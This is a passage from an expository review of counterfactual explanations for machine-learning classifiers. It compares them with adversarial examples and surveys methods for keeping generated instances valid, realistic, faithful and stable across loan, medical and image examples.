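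Browne and Swift report that changing one pixel is enough "in the majority of cases", but this holds only for the damaged set. Su and colleagues used a more restricted attack on the original CIFAR-10 pictures and succeeded on 23% to 35% of them. On larger ImageNet photographs, using an early network called AlexNet, they succeeded on 16%. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 studies in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* and describe the weakness as more pronounced in low-resolution images and shallow networks, where each pixel has more influence. They also criticise the field for relying too much on toy benchmarks.

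Browne and Swift's point still holds with the lower numbers because it needs only one case. Suppose the program reports, "If the pixel in row 9, column 20 had been yellow, the classifier would have labelled this picture a frog." The sentence is true, mentions one change and contrasts two classes. A reader can repeat it, but she can't tell how a yellow pixel one row lower would affect the label, or how the same pixel would affect it in another picture. She fails the part of the interpretability test that requires predicting new decisions.

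Measuring the distance between pictures by how similar they look to people, instead of by counting pixels, would probably make things worse, though a defender of Wachter and colleagues could propose it. Freiesleben (2020) points out in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that many adversarial images look almost identical to the originals. A distance based on human vision would rate them as extremely close, so the search would still return them.

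Wachter and colleagues' other, informal reason is that altered images lie slightly outside the "space of real-images", so they don't come from a possible world. They add that counterfactuals need more research before anyone can rely on them to explain decisions about images. Browne and Swift answer that people see manipulated images all the time, and that adversarial images still fool classifiers outside the computer.

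The evidence for this comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They altered images by at most 16 steps on the 256-step brightness scale, a change that people see as slight noise if they notice it at all. They printed the images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone under ordinary indoor lighting, and ran the cropped photos through the Inception v3 network. The network still misclassified a large fraction of them, although Kurakin and colleagues had done nothing to prepare the images for the camera. In a demonstration, a phone app recognised a washing machine in the clean print but not in the altered ones. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cautions that such prints seem to work only when they are directly in front of the camera, with small variations in light, distance and angle.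 Other attacks have used solid objects, however. Freiesleben mentions a 3-D printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle.

These experiments show that adversarial images are physically possible, but not that they resemble the training data, which is probably what Wachter and colleagues had in mind, so this answer succeeds only in part. But a lack of realism doesn't explain why people understand some counterfactuals and not others. If a bank tells a 30-year-old that she would have got the loan with 40 years of employment, she will understand immediately, even though that is impossible. Freiesleben argues that many adversarial images are realistic but unlike anything in the training data, and people still can't interpret the change. Realism matters for other reasons and should be checked separately.

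### Whether the classifier has to be wrong

Freiesleben suggests that an adversarial example has to be misclassified, while a counterfactual can be classified correctly or incorrectly, a difference neither side had considered. Imagine a classifier for handwritten digits that is right about every image that has a correct label. A search that starts from a 3 might return a similar-looking 9. That image is a counterfactual, but it isn't adversarial, because it does show a 9. Such a classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same thing.

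Freiesleben adds a smaller difference, which is that an adversarial example only has to be near the original, while a counterfactual has to be as near as possible. Suppose a woman would get a loan if her salary were higher, but the explanation describes a man with that higher salary. She would conclude that her gender had counted against her, even if the classifier ignores gender. An attacker wouldn't care about the unnecessary change of gender.

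The thought experiment shows that the two terms have different meanings, but it doesn't explain why one kind of result is harder to read. In Freiesleben's own example of an attack on a bank, an applicant gets a loan by claiming on the form to have two more pets than she has. The bank's program is wrong about her, so the false application counts as adversarial. Yet anyone can understand the sentence "With two more pets, you would have got the loan", and it reveals something odd about how the bank makes decisions.

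For loans, it is also unclear what counts as a mistake. Someone can check whether a picture shows a washing machine, but Browne and Swift observe that a loan decision determines who gets the money rather than predicting a fact that could be checked independently. Nobody can look up whether an invented applicant with an income of £42,000 would have repaid. Freiesleben concedes that true labels are often difficult to obtain or unknown, and restricts the term "adversarial" to inputs that have a true label.

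Browne and Swift overlook one way that misclassification matters for pictures. If a classifier separated 3s from 9s where people do, the search would have to keep changing pixels until a person also began to see a 9, or until the image became a smudge that was no digit at all. The individual pixels would still be meaningless, but a person could see the overall change. Real networks put the boundary elsewhere, and Freiesleben explains why a search so often finds images that networks and people classify differently. The training images cover a tiny part of the enormous space of possible images, and different classes lie far apart, so the nearest image with a different label is likely to be one for which training gave the network little guidance. Tables usually have fewer inputs with simpler relationships between them, and changing one or two attributes often leaves those relationships intact.

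Freiesleben also objects that if meaning were the crucial difference, as Browne and Swift claim, people who attack classifiers of tabular data could simply borrow counterfactual methods, yet some have built special methods that change the attributes experts consider irrelevant. This objection is weak, because attackers who want to escape notice have a reason to build their own tools even if everyone can understand the results. A better objection is that some methods seem to produce meaningful counterfactuals for images without using any concepts from inside the network. This counts against a strict version of Browne and Swift's view, in which each changed input has to mean something by itself.

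Freiesleben agrees that the difference is "semantic in nature", which narrows the disagreement. He defines a counterfactual explanation as a counterfactual presented in a way that a human can understand. An altered image can therefore be a good counterfactual instance but not an explanation, because nobody can present it in a way that makes sense.

### What an unreadable change still reveals

A change too small for people to see can still reveal something about the classifier. Freiesleben describes a 2019 theory by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples arise because classifiers learn patterns that predict the class very well in the training data but that people don't use. These patterns are fragile, so a tiny change to an image can alter them. If the theory is right, the noise in an adversarial image is evidence of what the classifier relies on. A clearer image with an obvious change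 might please the reader more but be less faithful to the model.

Engineers can learn from adversarial examples, especially when the change forms a pattern they can see. In another of Freiesleben's examples, a postal service's digit reader misreads a 0 surrounded by stray dots as a 5. An engineer who sees the altered image can describe the fault in a few words and collect more dotted images for training.

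The reply is less useful to a person who has one picture and one decision. If she can't see the change, she learns that the classifier responds to something invisible to her. That may be a good reason to trust it less, but it doesn't help her predict what the classifier will do next. The altered image is accurate evidence about the model, but she can't interpret it without having the change described in terms she understands.

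### Tables that nobody can read

A more direct test of Browne and Swift's view is to take an explanation that works and remove only the meaning. Suppose the bank loses the labels on its two columns. Its formula is now

*z* = 0.1 × *x*₁ + 0.4 × *x*₂ − 5

and the applicant hears: "Your *x*₁ was 30. If it had been 42.1, you would have been in class 1." The decision boundary hasn't moved. The counterfactual is still valid, just as sparse and just as close. An attentive reader might even guess that an *x*₁ of 47 would also lead to class 1, since the example suggests that a higher value helps. But she can no longer rely on what she knows about income and loans, compare the 30 with her payslip, or think about how to raise it. Only the names have gone, so this test supports Browne and Swift better than their own argument by elimination does.

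It also disproves the rule that tables are readable and pixels are not. Many real tables have columns like *x*₁, and codes are a common example. An applicant can't interpret "If your occupation had been 7 instead of 3" until somebody gives her the list of occupations.

Combined columns are harder to repair. Suppose the bank merges the two attributes into one, *c* = 0.1 × income + 0.4 × years employed, before passing it to the classifier. The applicant's *c* is 3.8, and she needs more than 5. An explanation with these numbers is as sparse as possible because it changes only one attribute, but she can't tell what *c* measures. Even if the bank tells her the formula, many combinations of income and years employed would produce the same value. People can understand some combined attributes, such as the ratio of debt to income, because they already have a name for them. The applicant would still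 have to work out whether to borrow less or earn more.

Whether a column of specialist measurements is meaningful depends on the reader, so any classification of it has to specify who the reader is. Wachter and colleagues' diabetes example gives a serum insulin level of 154.3 without a unit. Most people don't know whether that is high, what a normal level would be or what might change it. A doctor who treats diabetes would know at least some of this.

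A familiar attribute may not correspond to anything a person does. Naggita, Walter and Blum (2025), in *Learning Actionable Counterfactual Explanations in Large State Spaces*, call explanations based on single attributes "overly specific", giving the example of increasing coding experience from 4 years to 5 or more. Suppose a health classifier uses the grams of fibre and carbohydrate a person eats each day, and the counterfactual raises one and lowers the other. Both attributes are familiar from food labels, but people change them by changing what they eat, and nearly any change of diet alters fibre, carbohydrate and several other attributes together.

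Naggita and colleagues therefore let the program choose among actions instead of attribute values. In one version, each action satisfies the classifier's requirements for certain attributes, and the program looks for the set of actions that meets all the requirements at the lowest total cost. In another, the actions change the attributes by various amounts, and the program finds the lowest-cost combination that reverses the decision of a linear classifier. Someone has to specify how each action affects the attributes, or the program has to learn this from data. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) proposes learning suitable recommendations from past cases, such as records of health interventions or of school counsellors' successful advice about colleges.

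Actions are better for recourse, but they can be worse for understanding. If a patient learns from the program that a different diet would have put her in the low-risk class, she knows what to do, but not whether the classifier responded to the fibre, the carbohydrate or both. She would have trouble predicting how it would classify somebody who ate more fibre and changed nothing else. A program could report both the action and the attributes it affects, but the explanation would be longer.

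The rule about pixels fails too. Freiesleben reproduces digit images from other researchers, including a counterfactual that turns a 6 into a 5. The program changed pixel values, but a person can see from the result that the classifier relies on the line at the lower left. Whether people can interpret a counterfactual also depends largely on the unit that the search may change. Wachter and colleagues mention earlier work by Martens and Provost, who explained why a classifier had labelled a web page "adult" by finding words whose removal would change the label. A reader can make sense of a missing word, but if the program had changed individual letters, the result might have looked like a typing error.

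### Judging an input

Whoever designs an explanation can ask whether this particular reader can name the input, picture the change and see its bearing on the decision. The last question needs some care. It doesn't ask whether the input is a good basis for the decision, but whether the reader can form a reasonable expectation of how other values would affect the outcome. For a few of the inputs discussed so far, the answers might be:

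| Changed input | Reader | Can name it | Can picture the change | Can see its bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, £30,000 to just over £42,000 | Loan applicant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two more pets | Loan applicant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Occupation, code 3 to code 7 | Applicant without the list of codes | No | No | No |
| Serum insulin, to 154.3 | Patient | Only by repeating the term | No | Barely |
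| Serum insulin, to 154.3 | Diabetes specialist | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Colour of one pixel | Person looking at the photograph | Only by its position | Yes | No |

The single-pixel example shows why the designer has to ask all three questions. A reader can point to a yellow dot and picture it, but she still has no idea why it should make the classifier label an image a frog. The explanation about pets fails on the same question, but it is more useful because the applicant can ask the bank why it counts pets at all and test a rough guess, such as that owning three would also help. A reader has nothing similar to ask or guess about a yellow dot.

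If too many answers are "no", the safest remedy is to train the classifier on inputs that people understand. For loans, this may have few drawbacks. For images, it would mean giving up the ability of deep networks to work on raw data without anyone defining the relevant features by hand, which Browne and Swift, quoting other researchers, call their "key advantage". Browne and Swift would prefer to find meaning in the network's hidden units, but in 2020 they considered this problem far from solved. The other option is to keep the classifier and let the search change something larger than a pixel, such as a line or a region of the picture.

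## Checking that the generated instance is realistic and faithful

Named attributes make a counterfactual readable, but it can still describe an impossible instance or include changes that made no difference to the classifier's output. A program can run a series of checks for these problems before anyone sees the explanation. Most of these checks have a drawback, usually a larger change to the original instance and sometimes no explanation at all.

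### Impossible values and fixed attributes

The easiest check is to run the classifier once more on the finished counterfactual instance. This catches searches that stopped short of the boundary and errors introduced after the search. The loan applicant's closest counterfactual keeps her two years of employment and raises her income from £30,000 to just over £42,000. If the program rounds this to £42,000, her score is exactly 0 and the bank refuses her, so the check has to come after the rounding.

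A valid instance can still contain a value that nobody could have, such as the race of 0.3 in the law-school example. Caps keep numerical attributes within a sensible range and add almost no computation. Categorical attributes are harder to handle. Wachter and colleagues ran the search once for each category of race, but with several attributes this method needs a run for every combination of categories. One yes-or-no attribute takes two runs, and ten take 1,024.

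*Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) places the categories of an attribute such as occupation on a number line, with similar categories close together. The method estimates the difference between two categories using either the classifier's predictions or the other attributes of the people in each category. The search moves along this line, and the method converts each position to the nearest category before running the classifier. On census data, this put levels of education in a common-sense order. Occupations may not fit as neatly on a single line, in which case some distances between them will be misleading.

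The program can also hold an attribute at its original value, which prevents useless advice such as becoming younger. This helps with recourse but can hide what the classifier depends on. If the program had kept race fixed in the law-school network, the two black students would not have learned that race mattered.

### Attributes that change together

At her current income, the applicant needs just over three more years of employment. But her pay would probably rise during that time. If her income rose by £1,000 with each year of work, each of those years would add 0.5 points to her score instead of 0.4, and she would need just over 2.4 more years.

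The classifier contains no information about that £1,000. To include it, the program needs a causal model, which describes how much each attribute affects the others. A correlation in the bank's data isn't enough, because people with long careers may earn more for reasons unrelated to waiting.

Wachter and colleagues don't use a causal model, and they give two main reasons. First, people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their files, and it is sensible to treat such errors as independent. Mistyping someone's income, for example, doesn't change their years of employment. Second, accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to a layperson. For the diabetes data, someone would have to work out how age, body mass index and number of pregnancies affect one another. They accept that a causal model may help experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment, but they wanted to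 show how much is possible with few assumptions.

These reasons are convincing for understanding and contesting a decision, but less so for recourse. If the bank tells the applicant that she would get the loan with 4.5 years of employment and an income of £32,500, this may be a good forecast of when to reapply. But she can't tell whether the classifier's decision depends on her employment, her income or both. A counterfactual that changes one feature and keeps everything else the same would show this more clearly, though it would be a worse forecast.

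### Staying close to real data

A counterfactual can combine values that are each possible but unrealistic together. In an example from Van Looveren and Klaise, a model predicts that a house is worth less than £500,000, and the search raises the prediction above that figure by increasing only the number of bedrooms. With just one value changed, the new house remains fairly close to the training data as a whole. But its floor area is still typical of a cheaper house, so it is far from the houses in the data valued above £500,000. A check for data plausibility should therefore compare the counterfactual with real cases in the new class.

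Van Looveren and Klaise call a counterfactual "interpretable" if it is close to the training data, but a realistic instance doesn't necessarily help people predict the classifier's decisions. In an experiment by Kuhl and colleagues, people learned more from the counterfactuals closest to the original input than from plausible ones.

**A density limit.** Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, allow the search to end only where there are enough similar cases:

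minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) = *y*′ and *p*(*x*′) ≥ δ

Here *p*(*x*′) is the estimated density of the target class at *x*′, meaning how tightly packed that class's training cases are there, and δ is the lowest density allowed. Artelt and Hammer describe each class as a few bell-shaped clusters. For a single cluster, the limit becomes

(*x*′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x*′ − μ) + *c* ≤ δ′

where μ is the cluster's centre, Σ describes its width and tilt, and *c* and δ′ are constants. With two attributes, this is the inside of an ellipse. The program looks for the closest valid point in each ellipse and keeps the best one. For simple classifiers, such as linear models and decision trees, it can do this efficiently.

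Suppose the good borrowers in the bank's data cluster around an income of £50,000 and six years of employment, and the ellipse extends £8,000 and two years either side of these values. With the MAD-weighted L1 distance, the applicant's counterfactual moves from just over £42,000 and two years to about £45,000 and 4.4 years. It now resembles a real borrower, but it changes two attributes instead of one and is more than twice as far from the applicant.

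Artelt and Hammer measured the same trade-off on five data sets. Setting a minimum density, δ, raised the density of the counterfactuals every time, and the search took somewhat longer, for instance 70 milliseconds instead of 30. The counterfactuals also moved much further from the originals. For a simple linear classifier, the median distance rose from 36.7 to 110.1 on handwritten digits and from 5.2 to 49.6 on wine data. The increase in distance depends partly on δ, which Artelt and Hammer set at the median density of the training cases. Half of those cases would fail the check themselves, so a lower δ would be easy to defend.

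**A reconstruction term.** An autoencoder is a network that compresses an instance into a short code and then rebuilds it. After training on real data, it rebuilds familiar instances well and strange ones badly. Van Looveren and Klaise describe a method by Dhurandhar and colleagues that adds the error to the search as a penalty:

γ × ‖*x*′ − AE(*x*′)‖²

AE(*x*′) is the rebuilt instance, the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences, and γ sets the weight of the penalty. The whole sum to minimise is then

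*c* × *L*pred + β × *L*₁ + *L*₂ + *L*AE

*L*pred is a penalty for staying in the original class, *L*₁ adds up the absolute changes, *L*₂ adds up the squared changes, and *L*AE is the reconstruction penalty.

This catches noise that doesn't resemble the data, but it has the weakness that the house example illustrates. An autoencoder that has learned all ten digits can reconstruct any of them well. In one of Van Looveren and Klaise's images, the search changed a 5 until the classifier labelled it a 3, but the autoencoder reconstructed it as a clear 5.

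**A pull toward a prototype.** Van Looveren and Klaise therefore add a penalty for being far from a typical member of the new class:

θ × ‖ENC(*x*′) − proto‖²

ENC(*x*′) is the autoencoder's compressed code for the altered instance. To find the prototype (proto), the program runs the classifier on a sample of training cases and compresses them. For each class, it averages the codes of the few cases nearest to the original instance. It then chooses the nearest average from another class. Without an autoencoder, it can use a nearby real case as the prototype and measure distance in the original attributes.

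On digits, this cut the average search time from 13.1 to 3.1 seconds. To measure realism, Van Looveren and Klaise trained a separate autoencoder on each class and divided the new class's reconstruction error by the old class's. A ratio below 1 means the image fits its new class better. The average was 1.56 with neither penalty, 1.36 with the reconstruction term and 1.16 with the prototype term, so even with the prototype term the average image still fitted its old class slightly better by this measure. On breast-cancer data, the ratio fell from 2.07 to 0.94. The counterfactuals in both experiments became less sparse, as one would expect if the program adds floor area along with bedrooms.

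**Search in a latent space.** REVISE, a method by Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, never edits the attributes directly. It uses a generative model, which has learned to produce complete instances from short codes. The set of possible codes is the model's latent space. The program minimises

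ℓ(*f*(*G*(*z*)), 1) + λ × *d*(*x*, *G*(*z*))

over the code *z*. *G*(*z*) is the instance that the generative model produces from the code, and ℓ penalises any result other than the desired class, written as 1. The program first finds the code for the original instance, then changes the code in small steps until the classifier's decision flips. Because every candidate comes from the generative model, related attributes tend to change together without anyone writing down rules for them.

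Related attributes don't always change together correctly. Joshi and colleagues show a credit-card customer whose highest bill in six months was 2,240 and whose latest bill was 2,050. For a neural network, REVISE changed these to about 1,549 and 2,060, which is impossible because the latest bill is one of the six. Joshi and colleagues point out the contradiction and suggest searching the attributes directly, with explicit constraints. A rule that compares the two numbers would catch the error, but a generative model only learns what is usual. *Clarity* (2022) also finds that REVISE's images are generally better and less noisy than those from a search over pixels, but that some are still unrealistic.

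### When the search finds nothing

Each constraint removes possible answers, and sometimes none remain. If the applicant asks the program to keep her income at £30,000, she can still get the loan with just over five years of employment. But that point lies outside the ellipse, as does every other point with her income. With the density limit, the program has to report failure, even though an understandable counterfactual exists.

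Penalties can also make a search fail, because it may end on an instance that scores well on realism and distance but doesn't cross the decision boundary. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, ran the prototype method on three data sets. It failed for more than half of the cases in each, finding valid results for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in a data set on obesity and 25 of 60 heart-disease cases.

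The prototype term may not be the only cause. Liedeker and colleagues explained an ensemble of decision trees, which is harder to search in small steps. They used only one search method, so we can't separate the two causes using their results. REVISE fails too. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a failure rate of 22% on handwritten digits.

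A search can fail even when a counterfactual exists. The mushroom classifier was almost perfect, so nearly any real poisonous mushroom would have been a valid counterfactual for an edible one. When a search fails, a program could return a real example like this, or loosen its constraints and tell the user it did. If it drops failed searches without reporting them, the people whose cases are hardest to explain get no explanation, and the average quality of the remaining explanations looks better than it should.

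### A path back to real cases

A classifier can also have small pockets where the decision differs from those for similar inputs. Suppose a bank's model approves incomes between £33,000 and £33,200 because of a quirk in training, then refuses everyone above that up to £42,000. The explanation "With £33,100, you would have got the loan" would be true, but the applicant would naturally and wrongly conclude that £35,000 is also enough.

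Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, propose a test for such pockets. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path that stays within its class connects it to a real training case that the classifier correctly puts in that class. A program can't check every point on a path, so it looks for a chain of points, all in the same class according to the classifier, with each less than a small distance ε from the next.

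Their algorithm measures how common unjustified counterfactuals are around an instance:

1. Find the nearest training case that belongs to the other class and that the classifier gets right.
2. Draw many random points in a ball around the instance that just reaches this case, and keep those that the classifier puts in the other class.
3. Set ε to the largest gap between any sampled point and its nearest neighbour. Group the kept points and the real case into clusters by linking those that are within ε of each other.
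4. Count the points in the real case's cluster as justified.
5. For the remaining clusters, sample a wider shell that reaches the next correctly classified case, and see whether they now connect to a real one. Repeat until every cluster has either connected or stopped growing.

The repetition matters because a cluster that looks isolated inside the ball may connect to a real case outside it. Laugel and colleagues trained classifiers on 70% of each data set and tested the remaining cases:

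| Data set | Classifier | Cases with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that are unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | Random forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Half-moons (artificial) | Random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston house prices | Random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Boston house prices | Support vector classifier | 29% | 6.1% |
| Criminal reoffending | Random forest | 81% | 26.6% |

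These rates describe the surroundings of a case, and a search doesn't necessarily end in a pocket, so the figure of 81% on its own would greatly exaggerate a real danger. Laugel and colleagues tested three search methods, including Growing Spheres, on cases where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The share of unjustified results was 30% to 37% on the flower data, but only 2% to 6% on the reoffending data, where pockets were most common.

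The test needs the training data and a very large number of queries, and Laugel and colleagues designed it for data with few attributes. Passing it doesn't make a counterfactual realistic. The bank's simple formula has a single connected region of approvals, so every approved point passes, including a 30-year-old with 40 years of employment. Laugel and colleagues also mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples pass. The test does catch one fault, an explanation that stops being true when the reader applies it to a slightly different case.

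### Realistic or faithful

The pocket at £33,100 is a bad basis for advice, but the bank's model does contain it. A program that uses any of these checks to remove every odd result may also remove the evidence that the classifier behaves strangely.

The density limit can mislead an applicant about how the classifier works. Suppose a second bank trains on the same data but learns a simpler rule that approves everyone who earns more than £42,000 and ignores length of employment. The applicant's density-limited counterfactual is again £45,000 and 4.4 years, because that is the nearest point inside the ellipse and both banks approve it. She will probably conclude that her short employment counted against her, even though it had no effect at the second bank. There, the extra 2.4 years came entirely from the data about other borrowers.

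Artelt and Hammer prove a general version of this. If several classifiers never make a mistake, they all have the same density-limited counterfactuals, and a program can compute these without running any of the classifiers. For a single instance, the classifier only needs to be right about that instance and about the nearest sufficiently typical case of each other class. Consistent with the theorem, a linear classifier and a decision tree tested on digit images had different closest counterfactuals but more or less identical density-limited ones. Artelt and Hammer present this as a convenience because it simplifies the search, but it is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know how a particular classifier decides.

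The prototype method can come close to the same result. Van Looveren and Klaise also tried leaving out *L*pred, the term that pushes the instance out of its original class. The classifier was still used to label the cases from which the prototypes were built and to check whether the decision had flipped, but it no longer guided the individual steps. This version was faster than the others and had the best realism ratio on digits, 1.10. An instance can therefore score high on realism even when the classifier has very little influence on how it is generated.

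In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) illustrate the conflict between realism and faithfulness with a network that recognises more than 90% of handwritten digits. They used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. Wachter and colleagues' search returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original, another method returned something like an adversarial example, and only REVISE produced a plausible 7. The network classified all three as 7s with high confidence, so validity alone doesn't show which image best explains its behaviour. The shape of REVISE's 7 may come from what the method's generative model learned about 7s rather than from the network.

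Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it fits the real data for the target class, and faithful if it fits what the classifier has learned about that class. To sample what the classifier treats as typical of the class, they start with random inputs and repeatedly adjust them to raise the classifier's raw score for the class, adding a little noise each time. They measure unfaithfulness as the counterfactual's average distance from these samples, and implausibility as its average distance from real cases.

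Their own method, ECCCo, minimises

classification loss + λ₁ × distance + λ₂ × energy + λ₃ × uncertainty

The energy is the negative of the raw score for the target class, so lowering it makes the instance more typical according to the classifier. For the uncertainty term, the program uses held-out data to determine which classes it can't reasonably exclude, and the more classes remain, the larger the penalty. The method doesn't use a second model of the data. The table shows results on Californian house prices for two groups of networks, one trained only to classify and the other trained to generate realistic data as well.

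| Networks | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Classification only | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Classification only | Wachter and colleagues' search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Classification and generation | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Classification and generation | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Classification and generation | Wachter and colleagues' search | 1.71 | 0.99 |

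REVISE's counterfactuals were far more realistic than ECCCo's and somewhat less faithful for the ordinary networks, but the two methods gave nearly the same results for the networks that had also learned to generate data. This supports Altmeyer and colleagues' main claim that a faithful method gives realistic counterfactuals only if the classifier has learned a realistic representation of the data. A strange counterfactual from ECCCo may therefore be due to a flaw in the classifier.

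But the measure favours ECCCo, because ECCCo lowers the same energy that Altmeyer and colleagues use to generate the samples. Unfaithfulness scores on digits also differed very little, ranging from 0.243 to 0.248 for the simplest network. Being typical of a class is only one meaning of faithfulness. The sentence about £42,000 is true of the first bank's classifier even if £42,000 is not a typical income for an approved applicant.

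A simpler check that fits the applicant's needs better is to undo each change separately and see how the score changes. At the second bank, setting her employment back to two years leaves the score unchanged, so that change doesn't belong in the explanation. At the first bank, doing the same lowers the score from about 1.3 to 0.3. The bank would still approve her, but employment clearly affects the score. This check takes one query per changed attribute. It requires the score, because the decision stays the same at both banks, and it can miss attributes that matter only in combination.

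The conflict would disappear if classifiers learned more sensible boundaries. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) try to do this by generating counterfactuals during training. In each round, the program searches for counterfactuals for some of the training cases, compares the finished ones with real cases from the target class, and adjusts the classifier to reduce the difference. It also uses unfinished ones as adversarial examples, training the classifier to label them correctly. The counterfactuals' implausibility fell by up to 90%, and the classifiers became harder to fool.

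The same training can make a classifier depend less on attributes that people can't change. In an illustration with age and debt, an ordinary classifier is about equally sensitive to both. After counterfactual training with age protected, its boundary tilts so that debt matters more. Across the experiments, the change needed to reach a valid counterfactual without altering protected attributes shrank by 19% on average. But the method treats each attribute separately, even though attributes such as age and education tend to rise together. It also replaces the classifier, so a bank can use it for its next model but not to explain a refusal already issued by its present one.

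### Similar explanations for similar people

A counterfactual can pass every check so far and still depend on trivial details. Suppose a bank approves anyone who earns more than £42,000 or has worked for more than five years. One applicant earns £30,000 and has worked for 2.5 years. Under the MAD-weighted distance, the income change she needs is slightly smaller than the employment change, so she hears that she needs £12,000 more. Another applicant has the same income but has worked about ten weeks longer. For him the employment change is smaller, so he hears that he needs 2.3 more years. Both explanations are true, but they give different reasons to two nearly identical applicants.

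In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) regard it as unfair when similar people get different counterfactuals, especially if one person's advice is much harder to follow than another's. They measure instability by changing an instance slightly, computing its counterfactual again and taking the distance between the two counterfactuals. For a linear classifier and Euclidean distance, they prove that random noise with a variance of 1 in each of *d* inputs moves the counterfactual by an average squared distance of *d* − 1. They conclude that instability grows with the number of inputs.

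That result is less alarming than it sounds, because the same noise moves the person by an average squared distance of *d*, so the two counterfactuals are slightly closer together than the two people. The recommended changes differ by an average squared distance of only 1, however many inputs there are. The bigger problem is that the recommendation can switch from one attribute to another, as it did with the two applicants. A program can reduce this problem by reporting both options.

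Artelt and colleagues also compared closest counterfactuals with density-limited ones, using three types of classifier. The table gives the range of median distances between the original and the repeated counterfactual, so lower numbers mean more stable explanations.

| Data set | Closest | Density-limited |
|---|---|---|
| Wine | 9.3–10.2 | 1.7–2.4 |
| Breast cancer | 23.3–24.1 | 21.4–23.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 53.7–57.7 | 48.8–49.5 |

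The density limit helped in every case, but the improvement was large only on the wine data. One reason it helped is that the cluster of good borrowers determines the counterfactual, which also made it unfaithful at the second bank. For example, an applicant with two years of employment gets the same density-limited counterfactual, an income of £45,000 and 4.4 years of employment, whether she earns £30,000 or £32,000.

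The classifier can change as well as the person. Suppose the first bank retrains its model and the constant in its formula goes from 5 to 5.1. An applicant who has meanwhile raised her income to £42,100 now scores −0.09, and the bank refuses her again. With £45,000 and 4.4 years, she would still have got the loan because that point is well inside the approved region. Advising a larger change can therefore be safer, even if it explains the original decision less exactly.

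Artelt and colleagues kept each classifier fixed, so their numbers don't cover retraining. Artelt and Hammer's comparison of a linear classifier with a decision tree gives some indication of its effect, although switching model types is a bigger change than retraining. With the density limit, the median distances from the original were similar for the two models on digits, at 110 and 115. On breast-cancer data they were 81 and 22, so the explanations still depended on the model despite the limit. These comparisons also assume that nobody is trying to deceive the applicant, but a company can deliberately build a model whose explanations mislead.

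## Making changes to images and texts readable

A program can change something larger than a pixel in an image by copying a region from another picture, having a generative model redraw the image, or switching a concept on or off inside a network. People may be able to name such changes. But each method also adds something that doesn't come from the classifier, such as another bird's beak or a generative model's version of a sick lung, so the viewer can't be sure which part of the change affected the decision.

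### Borrowing a region from another picture

Suppose a classifier labels a photo of a seabird an auklet, and the user wants to know why it isn't a cormorant. A method that Goyal and colleagues published in 2019 uses a second photo, which the classifier labels a cormorant. It searches for a region in each photo so that replacing the region in the first with the one from the second pushes the classifier toward "cormorant". If one swap isn't enough to change the label, the method keeps the best swap and adds another. The user sees both photos with the matching regions marked, for instance the two beaks.

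The program makes these swaps inside the network. The first layers turn each photo into a coarse grid of cells, and the program exchanges cells and then runs the remaining layers. A 7-by-7 grid allows 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible first swaps, few enough to try them all. The method needs access to the network's layers, so it doesn't work on a strict black box. The altered instance is also a mix of internal values that doesn't correspond to any actual photo.

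Since both regions come from real photos, nothing in them is invented. But the search doesn't require them to show the same part of the bird, so the swap that raises the score most might put a beak where a foot was. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) adds that requirement. Its explanations were 27% more consistent in this respect than a competing method's, and its program ran about ten times faster. The method also draws on several photos of the other class, which reduces the number of swaps, and lists the parts and attributes that contributed most to the decision. The list is an improvement because a marked beak alone shows the user where to look, but not whether its colour, length or shape made the difference.

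Goyal and colleagues tested their explanations on 26 people who were learning to tell bird species apart. According to Delaney and colleagues' review of the study, people who saw counterfactual regions classified 77.8% of the birds correctly, compared with 74.3% for those who saw ordinary highlighted regions and 71.1% for those who saw no explanation. These differences were significant only at confidence levels of 87% and 51%, below the usual 95%, and Delaney and colleagues estimate that the design needed more than 100 participants. Even a statistically significant result would have shown mainly that the explanations help people learn to recognise birds, which they can do without being able to predict when the classifier will mistake a cormorant for an auklet.

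### Translating an X-ray

Pneumonia often appears on an X-ray as cloudiness spread over part of the lung, which is hard to show by swapping a region. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2020) instead redraw the whole image with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more realistic images.

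Mertes and colleagues explained a neural network trained on 10,403 chest X-rays to separate normal lungs from cloudy ones. The network classified 91.7% of the test X-rays correctly. To translate images between the two classes, they adapted CycleGAN, an existing method that can, for example, change the style of a picture. CycleGAN doesn't need matching pairs of images, which is essential because a hospital won't have X-rays of the same patient at the same moment with and without pneumonia.

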